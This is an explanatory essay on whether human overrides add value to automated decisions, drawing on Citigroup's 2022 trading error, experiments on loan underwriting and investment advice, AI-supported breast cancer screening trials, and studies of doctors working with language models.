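Ten years after staff at Knight failed to stop faulty software, a person at Citigroup's London trading business made a mistake with an order, and software stopped most of it. Two regulators investigated, and the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) gives a minute-by-minute account.

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk of a client's trade. The tool for building such a basket of shares was unavailable, so the trader entered the order by hand and typed 58 million into the units box instead of the dollar box. Each unit was worth about $7,700, which made the order $444 billion. The trader then checked one field that normally shows the order's value. A data feed was down, so the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right. Other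 fields on the same screen showed the true value, but the trader didn't check them.

At 8:56 a pop-up box presented 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Most were soft blocks, which a trader can override, unlike the hard blocks also on the list. A soft block on the total value of the basket might have revealed the mistake, but because of the missing data it showed only that the system could not find the total. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), it was also at the bottom of the list. The trader overrode all the soft warnings with one click, then clicked "OK" in a last box to confirm an order worth about $196 billion.

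| What happened to the order | Stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks cancelled it at entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system did not accept it | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended it after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| It stayed active until the trader cancelled it | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the order by value. The trading algorithm also happened to help, because it was designed to spread the sales over the whole day.

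The people monitoring for such errors did not catch it. The usual monitoring team was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. As European share prices fell, that desk phoned others at the firm and read the news to find out why. A second team's software had filtered out nearly all the relevant alerts. That team e-mailed the covering desk at 9:31, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

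The trader found the mistake at 9:07, while looking at a different screen for another reason. That screen should have shown a bet of about $1.1 billion on rising share prices, but it showed a bet of $800 million on falling prices, and the amount was growing. The trader cancelled the order at 9:10, after several attempts. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million.

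A hard block on the total value of a basket would have prevented all of this. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, but the firm had not installed it in London. In March 2020, because of the pandemic, staff had also loosened a control that suspends trading in a stock when its price moves too far. They raised the threshold from 5% to 15% and never reviewed the change. The Prudential Regulation Authority had repeatedly complained about the firm's trading controls since 2018. Within two weeks of the error, Citigroup had installed the missing block and reset the price control. The two fines came to £61.6 million, more than the firm had lost on the trades. The Prudential Regulation Authority's fine was its first under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024).

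### How much can one ruined firm prove?

The soft blocks failed because they left the decision to the person whose mistake they were supposed to catch. That person had no reason to suspect a mistake, and having to click again gave them no new information. The hard blocks worked because the trader could not override them, but they were only as good as the levels people had chosen months or years earlier. Speed has removed people from individual trades, but someone still has to choose those levels, review them and decide when to stop trading.

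Knight's collapse shows that a missing control can destroy a firm, but not that human checks pay for themselves on average. We know about Knight's gaps because the firm failed, while firms with similar gaps and better luck aren't investigated. To apply the override rule here, we would need to know how often a given check prevents such an error. For example, a team of monitors that costs $5 million a year pays for itself if it reduces the yearly chance of a $460 million loss by more than about 1.1 percentage points. We can take the size of the loss from Knight's case, but we can't estimate the chance from it, and at Citigroup two teams of monitors missed the error.

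Some checks, such as having a second technician compare Knight's eight servers, take so little time that we can recommend them without those figures. Knight is weaker evidence for keeping people in charge of routine limits, because an automatic limit would have reacted faster than any person. People are more useful against errors that no limit anticipates. Citigroup's trader, for example, knew which direction the desk's position should be in and saw within minutes that it was the opposite.

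## Do lenders and investors earn more when people can overrule the model?

Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second, but a lender usually has at least a few minutes to decide on a loan, so a person can review every case. The results of loans and investments are also measured in money, which makes it easier to tell whether human review was worthwhile. In one large experiment, an algorithm alone earned more than human underwriters. At another lender, loan officers who could overrule the model earned more than the model would probably have earned by itself. Both results can be right because the people had different knowledge and jobs.

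### An algorithm against human underwriters

In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) studied an American company that buys subprime car loans, made to people with poor credit records. Car dealers send each customer's loan application to several lenders, which bid for the loan. From the end of 2012, the company randomly assigned each application to a human underwriter or an algorithm to decide whether to bid and on what terms.

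Across about 140,000 loans, the algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit than the underwriters' loans and defaulted 6.8% less often. Both differences are relative. Nearly a quarter of all the loans defaulted, so the algorithm's default rate was about 1.6 percentage points lower. The algorithm also charged higher interest rates, according to a 2020 version of the paper by Jansen and colleagues. Some borrowers were still repaying, so the profit figure relies partly on a statistical model's forecast of how many would default. It counts only the loans' cash flows, so any savings on underwriters' pay would be extra.

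People did as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complicated ones. Defenders of human underwriting have usually argued the opposite, that people are better at judging applicants with a bad credit history or a low income.

However, no underwriter in this experiment reviewed the algorithm's decisions. Someone who is worse than the algorithm overall may still catch some of its mistakes, so the result doesn't show what a person who could overrule the algorithm would have added. In a paper on why lenders stop short of automating fully, Khoei points out that some still rely mainly on people despite the measured gains from automation. One good reason would be that people learn things about borrowers that aren't in the model's data.

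### What people know about borrowers

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested this with 428 companies that sell to other businesses on credit. Credit2B, a scoring firm, predicts how likely each customer is to pay on time and recommends a credit line, the most that the supplier should let the customer owe. On 30 November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the suppliers got a slider for raising or lowering the recommendation, and were told to use it to apply their expertise and private information.

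Suppliers with the slider moved further from the recommendations than suppliers without it, by an extra 18% of the credit line. They made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, and shifted credit towards customers with weaker scores without lending more overall. Late payments over the next two months fell 13% more than at the other suppliers, although payments should have got worse if the scores had captured everything.

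The gain came from privately owned customers with no social media accounts. The slider made no measurable difference for listed companies or for private ones that used social media, presumably because the model already had enough data on them. A supplier may know far more than the model about an obscure customer, for example from the customer's plans for future orders or from years of conversations with its owner. This soft information seems to have helped here only when little public information was available.

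The suppliers without the slider still used some discretion. Before the experiment, both groups lent amounts that differed from the recommendations by an average of about half the credit line. Costello and colleagues therefore compared more human discretion with less, and they say they were not testing whether the person or the machine was better.

Where several suppliers were competing for the same customer, however, those with the slider ended up with more late payments than those without it. Their total orders also rose 68% more. Costello and colleagues suggest that these suppliers accepted more risk to win business, which a model trained only to predict late payment would never recommend. That is plausible, but the 68% is doubtful because the order figures rely partly on customers' own projections and don't show which customers placed the orders, and total credit did not grow. Nobody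 measured whether the extra sales made up for the extra risk.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a comparison with the machine alone. It studies a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Loan officers made the lending decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI system made all of them from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then brought officers back to make the final decision on the AI's recommendations, for two reasons. A new 24% cap on its interest rates limited the AI's ability to offset risk by charging risky borrowers more. Competition also pushed the company towards a broader range of small businesses, for which soft information presumably matters more.

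The AI system uses over 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. An officer then talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and decides. Chen and colleagues examined 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The average loan earned 13,153 yuan, against an estimated 12,109 yuan if the company had followed the AI. The officers added 1,044 yuan (about $145) per loan, or 9%, even though they lowered the profit on 43% of the loans. The average officer approved about 790 loans that year, so the gain comes to roughly 830,000 yuan per officer. That gain has to cover the officer's pay, including pay for time spent on applications that didn't lead to a loan.

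The figure for the AI is an estimate because nobody can observe what would have happened without the officers. For the 61% of loans in the sample that the AI had recommended rejecting, Chen and colleagues assume that the company would have lent to somebody else at the previous month's average interest rate, and that this borrower would have repaid as reliably as the original one. If the AI was right that the original applicants were riskier, the estimate understates how well it would have done alone. The error is probably modest, since very few borrowers in the sample failed to repay what they had borrowed.

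The officers' extra profit also came largely from lending more. Their credit lines were 27% larger than the AI recommended and produced 9% more profit, so they earned less per yuan of credit. That works better for a company with spare money to lend than for one that is short of it.

The profit figures leave out harm to borrowers and their families. The company recovers most of its money partly because it collects aggressively. Its collectors may contact a borrower's relatives and business associates to shame the borrower into paying, and China generally does not allow personal bankruptcy. An officer who approves too large a loan can therefore still make money for the company while the borrower's family suffers.

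An article from the World Economic Forum (2014) had already concluded that loan officers added value to an automated model that used more than 700 facts about each borrower. The Chinese company's model had nearly thirty times as many variables, and its officers still seem to have known something useful. The officers had to write down their reasons, so Chen and colleagues could check which kinds of knowledge went with higher profits. The table shows how much more or less the officers added in different circumstances, in percentage points of the amount borrowed. For comparison, they added 0.21 points on the average loan.

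| Circumstance | Difference in what the officer added |
|---|---|
| The officer noted support from the borrower's family | +0.46 |
| The officer explained a lawsuit or odd cash flow | +0.44 |
| A client or acquaintance had recommended the borrower | +0.22 |
| The officer approved the loan at a peak hour | −0.23 |
| The officer was behind colleagues in approvals | −0.70 |
| The officer and the borrower came from the same province | −1.00 |
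| The borrower also had loans from other lenders | −1.47 |

The last row resembles the result for complicated car loans. Chen and colleagues read it as a sign of algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. The officers may also have found these cases hard. Either way, "give people the difficult cases" is poor advice unless we say what makes the cases difficult. People did badly when they had many figures to weigh, but well when the figures left out the important facts.

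### Paid to say yes

The American underwriters earned commission, and they had to win an auction to make a loan. A lower interest rate makes winning more likely but leaves the company with a less profitable loan. This conflict of interest is another possible explanation for the underwriters' poor results, besides the difficulty of the task.

The company restricted loans above 125% of the car's value, or $12,500 on a $10,000 car, when the borrower was high-risk. Jansen and colleagues found that loans people had approved bunched right at that limit, as they would if underwriters were pushing risky loans as far as the rules allowed. The algorithm's advantage was larger at such thresholds. Discussing the research, Indarte (2021) summarised this as people doing worst where they had most to gain from strategic manipulation, and asked how far the findings would apply elsewhere. Underwriters on a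 fixed salary might well have done better, so part of the 10.2% may be due to a bad pay scheme.

The Chinese company had a similar problem, and changed its rules halfway through 2024, the year that Chen and colleagues studied. Until then, it judged officers without explicitly considering the quality of their loans. A large screen in the meeting room showed approvals in real time, so officers could see when they were falling behind. From 1 July, half of an officer's evaluation depended on the default rate of loans approved in the previous 12 months.

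Favouritism then did much less harm. A shared home province had reduced what officers added by 1.57 points in the first half of the year, but the reduction in the second half was only 0.31 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Chen and colleagues also found that officers made better use of soft information. Notes about family support were associated with an extra 0.79 points in the second half, up from 0.20 in the first.

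But the officers' other weaknesses got worse. Approving loans at peak hours had made no difference before July but led to a loss of 0.60 points afterwards. Losses also grew on borrowers with several loans and when an officer was behind colleagues. Perhaps officers who had more to lose from a default worked harder, tired sooner and trusted the AI less. One of them told the researchers that, after more than ten years in the job, "we have better judgement than the model." The new evaluation may not explain all the changes, good and bad, because the company also separated its loan and sales departments around that time.

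### Fewer and better overrides

*The Power of Disagreement*, a field experiment by Tian Lu, varied whether loan evaluators could see the main reasons behind an algorithm's recommendation, as Lu explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*. It did not simply prompt evaluators to disagree, so it is not clear support for a lender encouraging its officers to disagree with the model, even if officers sometimes know better.

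When evaluators saw the algorithm's reasons, a larger share of their overrides corrected an error, though they did not override it much more often. They became better at noticing when the reasons did not fit together, for example if the algorithm rejected an applicant but listed mostly favourable facts. They approved good applicants whom the algorithm would have rejected, without significantly increasing the number of approved borrowers who defaulted. Evaluators and the algorithm together did better than either alone, although too much disagreement made decisions worse.

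In a related experiment at a large Asian microloan company, Lu and Zhang (*1 + 1 > 2?*) found that evaluators made the best decisions when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations. This combination prompted them to rethink their first judgments and also reduced gender bias.

### Analysts and hedge funds

Investment firms can use a person's judgment without giving that person the last word. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) built an "AI analyst" that predicts share prices from company reports and data on industries and the economy. Over 2001–2016 it beat 53.7% of the price forecasts that human analysts made. They then added the analysts' forecasts to the model's data. The combined model beat 57.3% of the human forecasts and did better than the AI alone in every year. It also made substantially fewer extreme errors,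 which matters a great deal when one very bad forecast could ruin an investor.

The analysts did better than the AI with small, rarely traded companies and with those whose value lies in intangible assets such as brands. They also did better when an industry was in distress, probably because such episodes are too rare for a model to learn much from. The AI did better when there was a lot of public information. The pattern was much the same in lending, where people helped most with obscure customers.

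In this study, by contrast, an analyst supplies a forecast and the model decides how much weight to give it. That can prevent some of the loan officers' problems, because a model trained on past forecasts can learn to discount a regular bias, such as habitual optimism. It doesn't protect against the model's own errors, since nobody reviews the final forecast. Cao and colleagues also measured accuracy, and better forecasts don't necessarily bring higher profits after trading costs.

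In *Man vs. Machine* (2017), Harvey, Rattray and colleagues studied over 9,000 hedge funds from 1996 to 2014. They compared systematic funds, in which a computer follows fixed rules with little or no daily intervention, with discretionary funds, in which people make the day-to-day decisions. Macro funds bet on broad movements, for example in currencies and interest rates, while equity funds trade shares. The returns below are yearly averages after fees, and exclude what investors could have earned from well-known market risks. Volatility measures how much the returns vary.

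| Type of fund | Return | Volatility | Return divided by volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro, systematic | 4.9% | 10.9% | 0.45 |
| Macro, discretionary | 1.6% | 5.1% | 0.31 |
| Equity, systematic | 1.1% | 3.2% | 0.34 |
| Equity, discretionary | 1.2% | 4.8% | 0.25 |

The systematic macro funds earned three times as much as the discretionary ones, but with twice the volatility. An investor could have got a mix of risk and return similar to that of the discretionary funds by putting less money into the systematic ones, so the last column, which adjusts for risk, is the fairer comparison. On that measure, systematic funds did slightly better in both the macro and equity groups. Harvey and colleagues call the risk-adjusted results similar. They also found that returns varied widely among funds of the same type, so choosing a good fund mattered about as much as choosing a type.

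All four researchers had worked for or advised Man Group, which runs systematic funds, so they had an interest in showing that investors' distrust of such funds was mistaken. They sorted the funds by searching their descriptions for words like "algorithm" and "computer". But a discretionary manager may use models heavily, and people write the rules that a systematic fund follows, so the study can't isolate the value of being able to overrule a model. At most, it suggests that daily human decisions brought no obvious advantage or penalty in those years. Nearly two decades of competition had not driven out discretionary funds, which still held 74% of the money at the end of 2014.

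### Advice that clients follow

A person can also raise returns without improving the advice. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large German savings bank that was considering offering its customers investments in personal loans. An AI model produced advice on these investments, which bankers saw before making the final decision on what to recommend. The bankers changed the kind of advice considerably, but its average quality stayed about the same, so judged by quality alone they only added cost.

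In the second stage, customers visiting a branch received money to invest and made an initial choice. They then received advice, at random, from the AI alone or from a banker working with the AI. A third group got the same banker's advice without learning that AI had played a part. Customers followed the advice more closely when a banker was involved, especially for riskier investments, and ended up better off as a result.

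They followed it about equally whether or not they knew that the banker had used AI, so they probably did not think a banker and a machine together would give better advice. A further online experiment pointed to emotional trust. People felt more comfortable taking a risk when a human backed the recommendation.

Suppose following some advice is worth €100 to a client, and 50% of clients follow it when it comes from an AI and 60% when it comes from a banker. The banker's involvement is then worth €10 per client on average, even if the advice is identical. Clients receive this benefit directly, while the bank gains only if they invest more or stay longer. Yang and colleagues did not measure whether clients did either. If following the advice cost a client €100, clients' greater trust in the banker would make them €10 worse off on average, and a bank that earned a fee on each investment could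 still profit.

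## Do doctors improve on what medical AI does alone?

Overrides are harder to judge in medicine than in lending, because the result is a patient's health rather than money and can take years to show. The best evidence on whether doctors add anything to an AI system comes from breast screening, because health services examine huge numbers of women in the same way and later learn which cancers they missed.

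Australia and many European countries use double reading, in which two specialists, usually radiologists, each examine a woman's mammogram (a breast X-ray). If they disagree, further readers or a group discussion resolve it, which the British service calls arbitration. The screening service then recalls the woman for more tests or clears her until the next round. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the readers flag, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom they clear. An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that is diagnosed before the next round.

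### Fewer radiologists with AI against more without

MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and helped radiologists spot suspicious areas. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The final results appeared in the *Lancet* in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection rates in the table's first row come from a review, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

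| | One or two radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. The "12%" in AusDoc's headline is much less certain. It is based on about 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers set out to show that AI support would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than a fifth, and they did.

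The gain in sensitivity is statistically firmer, but most of it comes from the extra 1.4 cancers found per 1,000 women, because sensitivity here is the number of cancers found divided by that number plus interval cancers. Some of those extra cancers would otherwise have become interval cancers, the next screening round would have caught others, and a few might never have made anyone ill.

A radiologist read every scan in both groups, so MASAI shows that fewer radiologists with AI can beat more radiologists without it, but not how the AI would have done alone. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) has the same limitation. In that study, German radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, with no more recalls.

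### What AI finds on its own

An earlier Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to testing AI alone. In 2021 and 2022, two radiologists and an AI system separately read the mammograms of 55,581 women in Stockholm. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reported in 2023 how many cancers each combination of readers had flagged.

| Readers | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists | 250 |
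| One radiologist and AI | 261 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 |

The AI did about as well as two radiologists, but they didn't find all the same cancers. One radiologist working alongside the AI found 15 cancers that it missed, or one for every 3,700 women whose scans the radiologist read. A second radiologist found eight more, or one for every 6,900 women.

The bottom row is guaranteed to be perfect, because the trial counted only cancers that at least one of the three readers had flagged. The label "AI alone" also overstates the AI's independence, since people discussed the flagged scans after the initial readings and decided whom to recall. Diagnostic Imaging (2023) reports that a radiologist paired with AI produced 21% more abnormal findings than two radiologists did, but 4% fewer recalls after people had filtered the AI's suggestions in discussion.

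A German study from 2026, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, found a similar pattern in 15,356 women. AI alone found 102 cancers, two human readers found 105, and the readers and AI together found 115.

Dividing the scans between people and AI can work better than having both read every scan. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* describes an older German study that tested this on past scans. The AI cleared about 63% of the scans, those it classified as normal with high confidence, and radiologists read the rest with its help. Sensitivity was 84.6% for the AI alone, 87.2% for the average radiologist and 89.8% for the combination, and specificity also improved. The AI was weaker than the radiologists in this study, so it is unsurprising that they improved on its results.

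More recent simulations used 149,105 past screenings from the Australian state of Victoria. The AI alone was better than the average radiologist, with a sensitivity of 75.0% against 66.3%, but two radiologists with arbitration reached 79.8%. With the AI as one of the two readers, sensitivity rose to 82.3%. In another simulation, the AI recalled the most suspicious cases and cleared the least suspicious ones by itself. This arrangement needed 81% fewer human readings and reached a sensitivity of 81.7%, which kept most of the improvement over the AI alone.

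The results of these simulations depend on how people respond to the AI. In the simulation where the AI was one of two readers, the gain in sensitivity disappeared once arbitrators deferred to the AI in roughly 30% of disagreements, regardless of who was right.

Spanish researchers have since tried letting AI clear some scans without human reading in a working screening programme. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) covers 31,301 women. Under the new strategy, scans the AI classed as low risk counted as normal, and two radiologists read the others with AI support. The radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%, and the detection rate rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. Recalls rose by 14.8%, more than the researchers had defined as acceptable. The increase came from ordinary mammograms. Recalls stayed about the same with digital breast tomosynthesis,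 which builds up a three-dimensional image.

Standard double reading continued in parallel, so no woman's care depended on a scan that no radiologist had read. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* reports that, according to the researchers, a service adopting the method would need automated checks on image quality and continuous monitoring of the AI.

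### When readers overrule the machine

Combining AI with people creates more disagreements, and somebody has to settle them. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) followed 10,889 women in the Aberdeen area of Scotland. Two people read each scan as usual. The AI then flagged 1,345 women whom they had not recalled. Human reviewers looked at these scans again, recalled 55 of the women, and found 11 cancers. Most reviews took less than 30 seconds.

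The reviewers narrowed 1,345 possible recalls to 55, and a fifth of the women recalled had cancer. But nobody yet knows how many of the other 1,290 had a cancer that the AI had correctly spotted, because the three-year follow-up is not complete. This is the selective labels problem again, since the service tests only the women it recalls.

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by using old mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. The women's health over the following 39 months was already on record. A Google AI system replaced one of the two original readers, and 22 specialists working in pairs arbitrated its disagreements with the other reader, as they would in practice. One centre also sent cases to arbitration when both readings recommended recall.

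The AI wrongly flagged healthy women 3,124 times, and the arbitrators correctly overruled it in 2,307 of those cases. They also overruled it on 93 women who did have cancer. The original readers had missed most of these cancers too, and they came to light between screenings or at the next round, three years later. Before arbitration, either the AI or the remaining human reader had flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers, which are those found between screenings. After arbitration, only 8.8% were still flagged. Arbitration therefore removed most of the AI's main advantage over people, which was detecting some cancers earlier.

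The doctors were right in 96% of these 2,400 overrides. The 2,307 correct overrides each saved a healthy woman from further tests, while the 93 wrong ones each delayed a cancer diagnosis. By the override rule, the overrides did more good than harm if a delayed diagnosis does less harm than about 25 false alarms. Many people would say that a delayed diagnosis does more harm than that.

The calculation is somewhat unfair to the arbitrators because in 36 of the 84 cancers with a recorded position, the AI flagged the right woman but marked the wrong place, so follow-up tests might have found nothing. If we count only the 48 cancers that the AI at least partly located, the break-even figure is about 48 false alarms. The readers also had a good reason for some of their decisions, since they could compare a scan with the woman's earlier ones, which the AI did not analyse. A spot that has not changed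 for years is usually harmless, though here the comparison sometimes misled them.

A companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), tested the same system without arbitrators on past scans from 115,973 women. The system's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, and it was also more sensitive than the final human decision after arbitration. The figures are low because they count cancers that appeared up to 39 months later, many of which nobody could have seen. Google employees took part in both studies.

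We can put the two studies together for the London centres. The figures for AI alone are approximate.

| | Women with cancer recalled | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 61% | 7.0% |
| Two human readers, with arbitration | 48.0% | 3.5% |
| One human reader and AI, with arbitration | 49.2% | 3.2% |

AI alone found more cancers but recalled twice as many healthy women. Testing whether people added anything would require making the AI stricter until it also recalled 3.2% of healthy women, and counting the cancers it still caught. Neither study reports that comparison. Kelly and colleagues say only that a stricter setting could reduce false alarms while keeping detection competitive. The result for bail decisions also depended on how strict the researchers made the algorithm.

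The companion study's live test is a better argument for human involvement than any of the accuracy figures. In the winter of 2023–24 the system ran at 12 London sites without affecting anyone's care. Kelly and colleagues had chosen its recall threshold using scans from 2016. At one screening service it flagged 11.3% of women, against 3.8% for the first human reader, and at the other it flagged 12.3%, against 5.3%. Newer X-ray machines were probably part of the cause. After about two weeks the researchers noticed and raised the threshold, which lowered the rates to 6.7% and 10%. If the system had been making recall decisions unmonitored, it would have recalled about one woman in eight or nine. To catch this, a person had to check the totals every week or two, but nobody had to read each scan.

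Advice from AI can also change how radiologists read scans. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* tested radiologists on 758 scans, half of which showed cancer. With AI support, their specificity rose from 67% to 86%, but their sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%. They missed 39 cancers that they had caught without the AI, and caught only 16 new ones. The AI's settings suited ordinary screening, where fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer, so the experiment exaggerates the danger. Still, the radiologists became more reluctant to flag scans when they had AI support, rather than simply adding its information to their own judgment.

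### Doctors and language models

Diagnosing a patient from a description is a broader task than reading a mammogram, and it has become a standard test for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In a 2024 trial, 50 American doctors worked through written cases, some with OpenAI's GPT-4 and some with ordinary reference tools. The doctors scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) lists this trial among several that compared doctors with AI.

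One explanation was that the doctors didn't know how to question a language model. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested whether a better arrangement would help. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case separately from the doctor, then write up where the two opinions agreed and disagreed and critique each diagnosis. Of the 70 doctors, 27 saw the AI's opinion first. The other 43 gave their own answer first and could then revise it.

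Doctors who saw the AI's opinion before giving their own scored 85%. Those who gave their own first scored 75%, then 82% after seeing the AI's. The cases and scoring were the same as in the 2024 trial and the model was similar, so most of the improvement probably came from how the doctors and the AI worked together. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not statistically different from the scores of the doctors who used it.

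| Task | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, 2024 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Treatment and management, 2025 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Difficult published cases, 2025 | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Diagnosis, Everett and colleagues, 2026 | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |

In every row, doctors scored higher with AI than without it, but never higher than the AI alone. The models, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, are now several generations old, so the gap between doctors and AI on such tests has probably grown.

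Bad advice from the AI also made some answers worse. For the group that answered first, Everett and colleagues looked separately at the score for the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer a doctor would act on. After the doctors saw the AI's opinion, this score rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%, though most of the drops were by a single point. We can't know from a written test how many of those drops would have hurt a patient.

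Doctors also influenced the AI. When the doctor answered first, the AI could read that answer before giving its own. In a sample of cases, the AI's list then included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A second opinion that partly copies the first is less likely to catch its mistakes. This may be why doctors' decisions about diagnosis and next steps were about nine percentage points better when the AI went first, though seeing the AI's answer first also makes it easier for a doctor to copy it.

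Mixed teams did better on breast scans, probably because human readers and image software make different mistakes. Kelly and colleagues found that one person and the AI together flagged 231 cancers that two people had missed, and missed 40 that two people had flagged. Those figures are from before arbitration, so they include flags that the team may not have acted on.

### The case for leaving doctors out

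*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026, argues against the view that doctors with AI will provide the best care and AI alone will be an inferior, cheaper substitute. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House adviser, wrote it with his research fellow Abe Baker-Butler and with Vinod and Neal Khosla.

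Their argument has three steps. First, language models already match or outperform doctors at five mental tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. Second, the gap will widen, because the models are improving while doctors who rely on them may lose skill. Third, when AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, it also outperforms the two together, so a doctor who is there to correct the AI will tend to make its results worse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some real medical work by 2030.

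In *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), Emanuel explained the third step to Southwick by supposing an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. To illustrate with our own numbers, suppose a doctor reviews 10,000 cases, catches 90% of the AI's errors, and wrongly overrules 1% of its correct answers. If the AI is right in 90% of cases, the doctor fixes 900 errors and spoils only 90 correct answers. If the AI is right in 99.9% of cases, the doctor fixes nine errors and spoils about 100 correct answers.

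So the argument is sound if two more assumptions hold. One is that both kinds of mistake do about the same harm. In this example, the doctor would still be worth having if a missed error did more than 11 times as much harm as a wrong override. Missing a heart attack could easily be that much worse than ordering an unnecessary blood test. The other assumption is that the doctor reviews every case. A doctor who saw only the doubtful ones would have far fewer chances to overrule a correct answer.

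The third step is also only a tendency. The experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues fit it on average, but with many exceptions.

Two of the authors, Vinod Khosla and his son Neal, would profit if health services accepted the argument. Vinod is a venture capitalist who invested early in OpenAI, and Neal runs Curai Health, an online primary care company. That is a reason to check their evidence carefully, but not to dismiss it.

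The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors and so has a stake in the question, disagreed. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026) that physicians have to be in the loop today, and he doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. His second point is about what patients want, and it might be true even if the model were more accurate. The German bank's customers, similarly, followed a banker's advice more closely than a machine's.

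Prasad, a physician who is more sympathetic to the *JAMA* article, answers that patients need human contact, but much of it doesn't have to come from a fully qualified specialist. An oncology nurse with a good bedside manner might provide it while the AI handles the diagnosis. On this view, people still contribute to care, but not by checking the AI.

Southwick reports that the cardiologist Eric Topol objected that the argument remains unproven because the studies were not of real-world medicine. Emanuel agrees that only a few studies took place in real clinical settings. He says such studies are rare because the lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment makes them hard to run.

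### Written cases and real patients

It matters that the cases were written down, mainly because somebody has already done part of the doctor's job. Whoever wrote the case has questioned the patient, examined them, and chosen which facts to include. Lenders' staff helped most when they knew something that was not in the model's data. In a written test, the doctor and the model get the same text, so the doctor has no such advantage and can only compete at reasoning from the facts on the page, where language models are strongest.

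In a clinic, a doctor can see that a patient is grey and sweating, or notice that the patient's story changes when a relative leaves the room. Some trials have used actors as patients, which tests whether the AI can ask the right questions, but the conversations took place by text chat, which doctors rarely use and which conveys only words. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* notes these limits for each study it lists.

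It also lists a study of 76 real emergency cases in which OpenAI's o1 model and doctors worked from the same records. At the first assessment, o1 identified the exact or nearly exact diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, against 55.3% for the doctors. So the AI's advantage doesn't depend on tidy written cases. But Narang (2026) points out that emergency decisions are often about which patients need attention first and where to send them. Adam Rodman, a physician who also worked on the trial by Everett and colleagues, sees the model as a second set of eyes. He told Narang that the result validates its diagnoses but doesn't mean that simply deploying it would change patient care.

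Another study compared AI recommendations with doctors' decisions in real online urgent-care visits. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* criticises it because the visits were for the simplest complaints, the judges knew which answers came from the AI, and the AI was not confident enough to recommend anything in 21% of cases. The last point need not count against the AI, since the referral arrangements in breast screening also require a system that can refer uncertain cases to a doctor. In urgent care, a doctor would then see about one patient in five instead of all of them.

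Even a correct diagnosis may not improve a patient's health. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji replies to the *JAMA* article that decades of attempts to improve hospital care have shown that better scores on a measurable step often fail to produce better results. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where a decision aid based on a language model improved how staff recorded diagnoses and treatment plans but did not change how often treatment failed.

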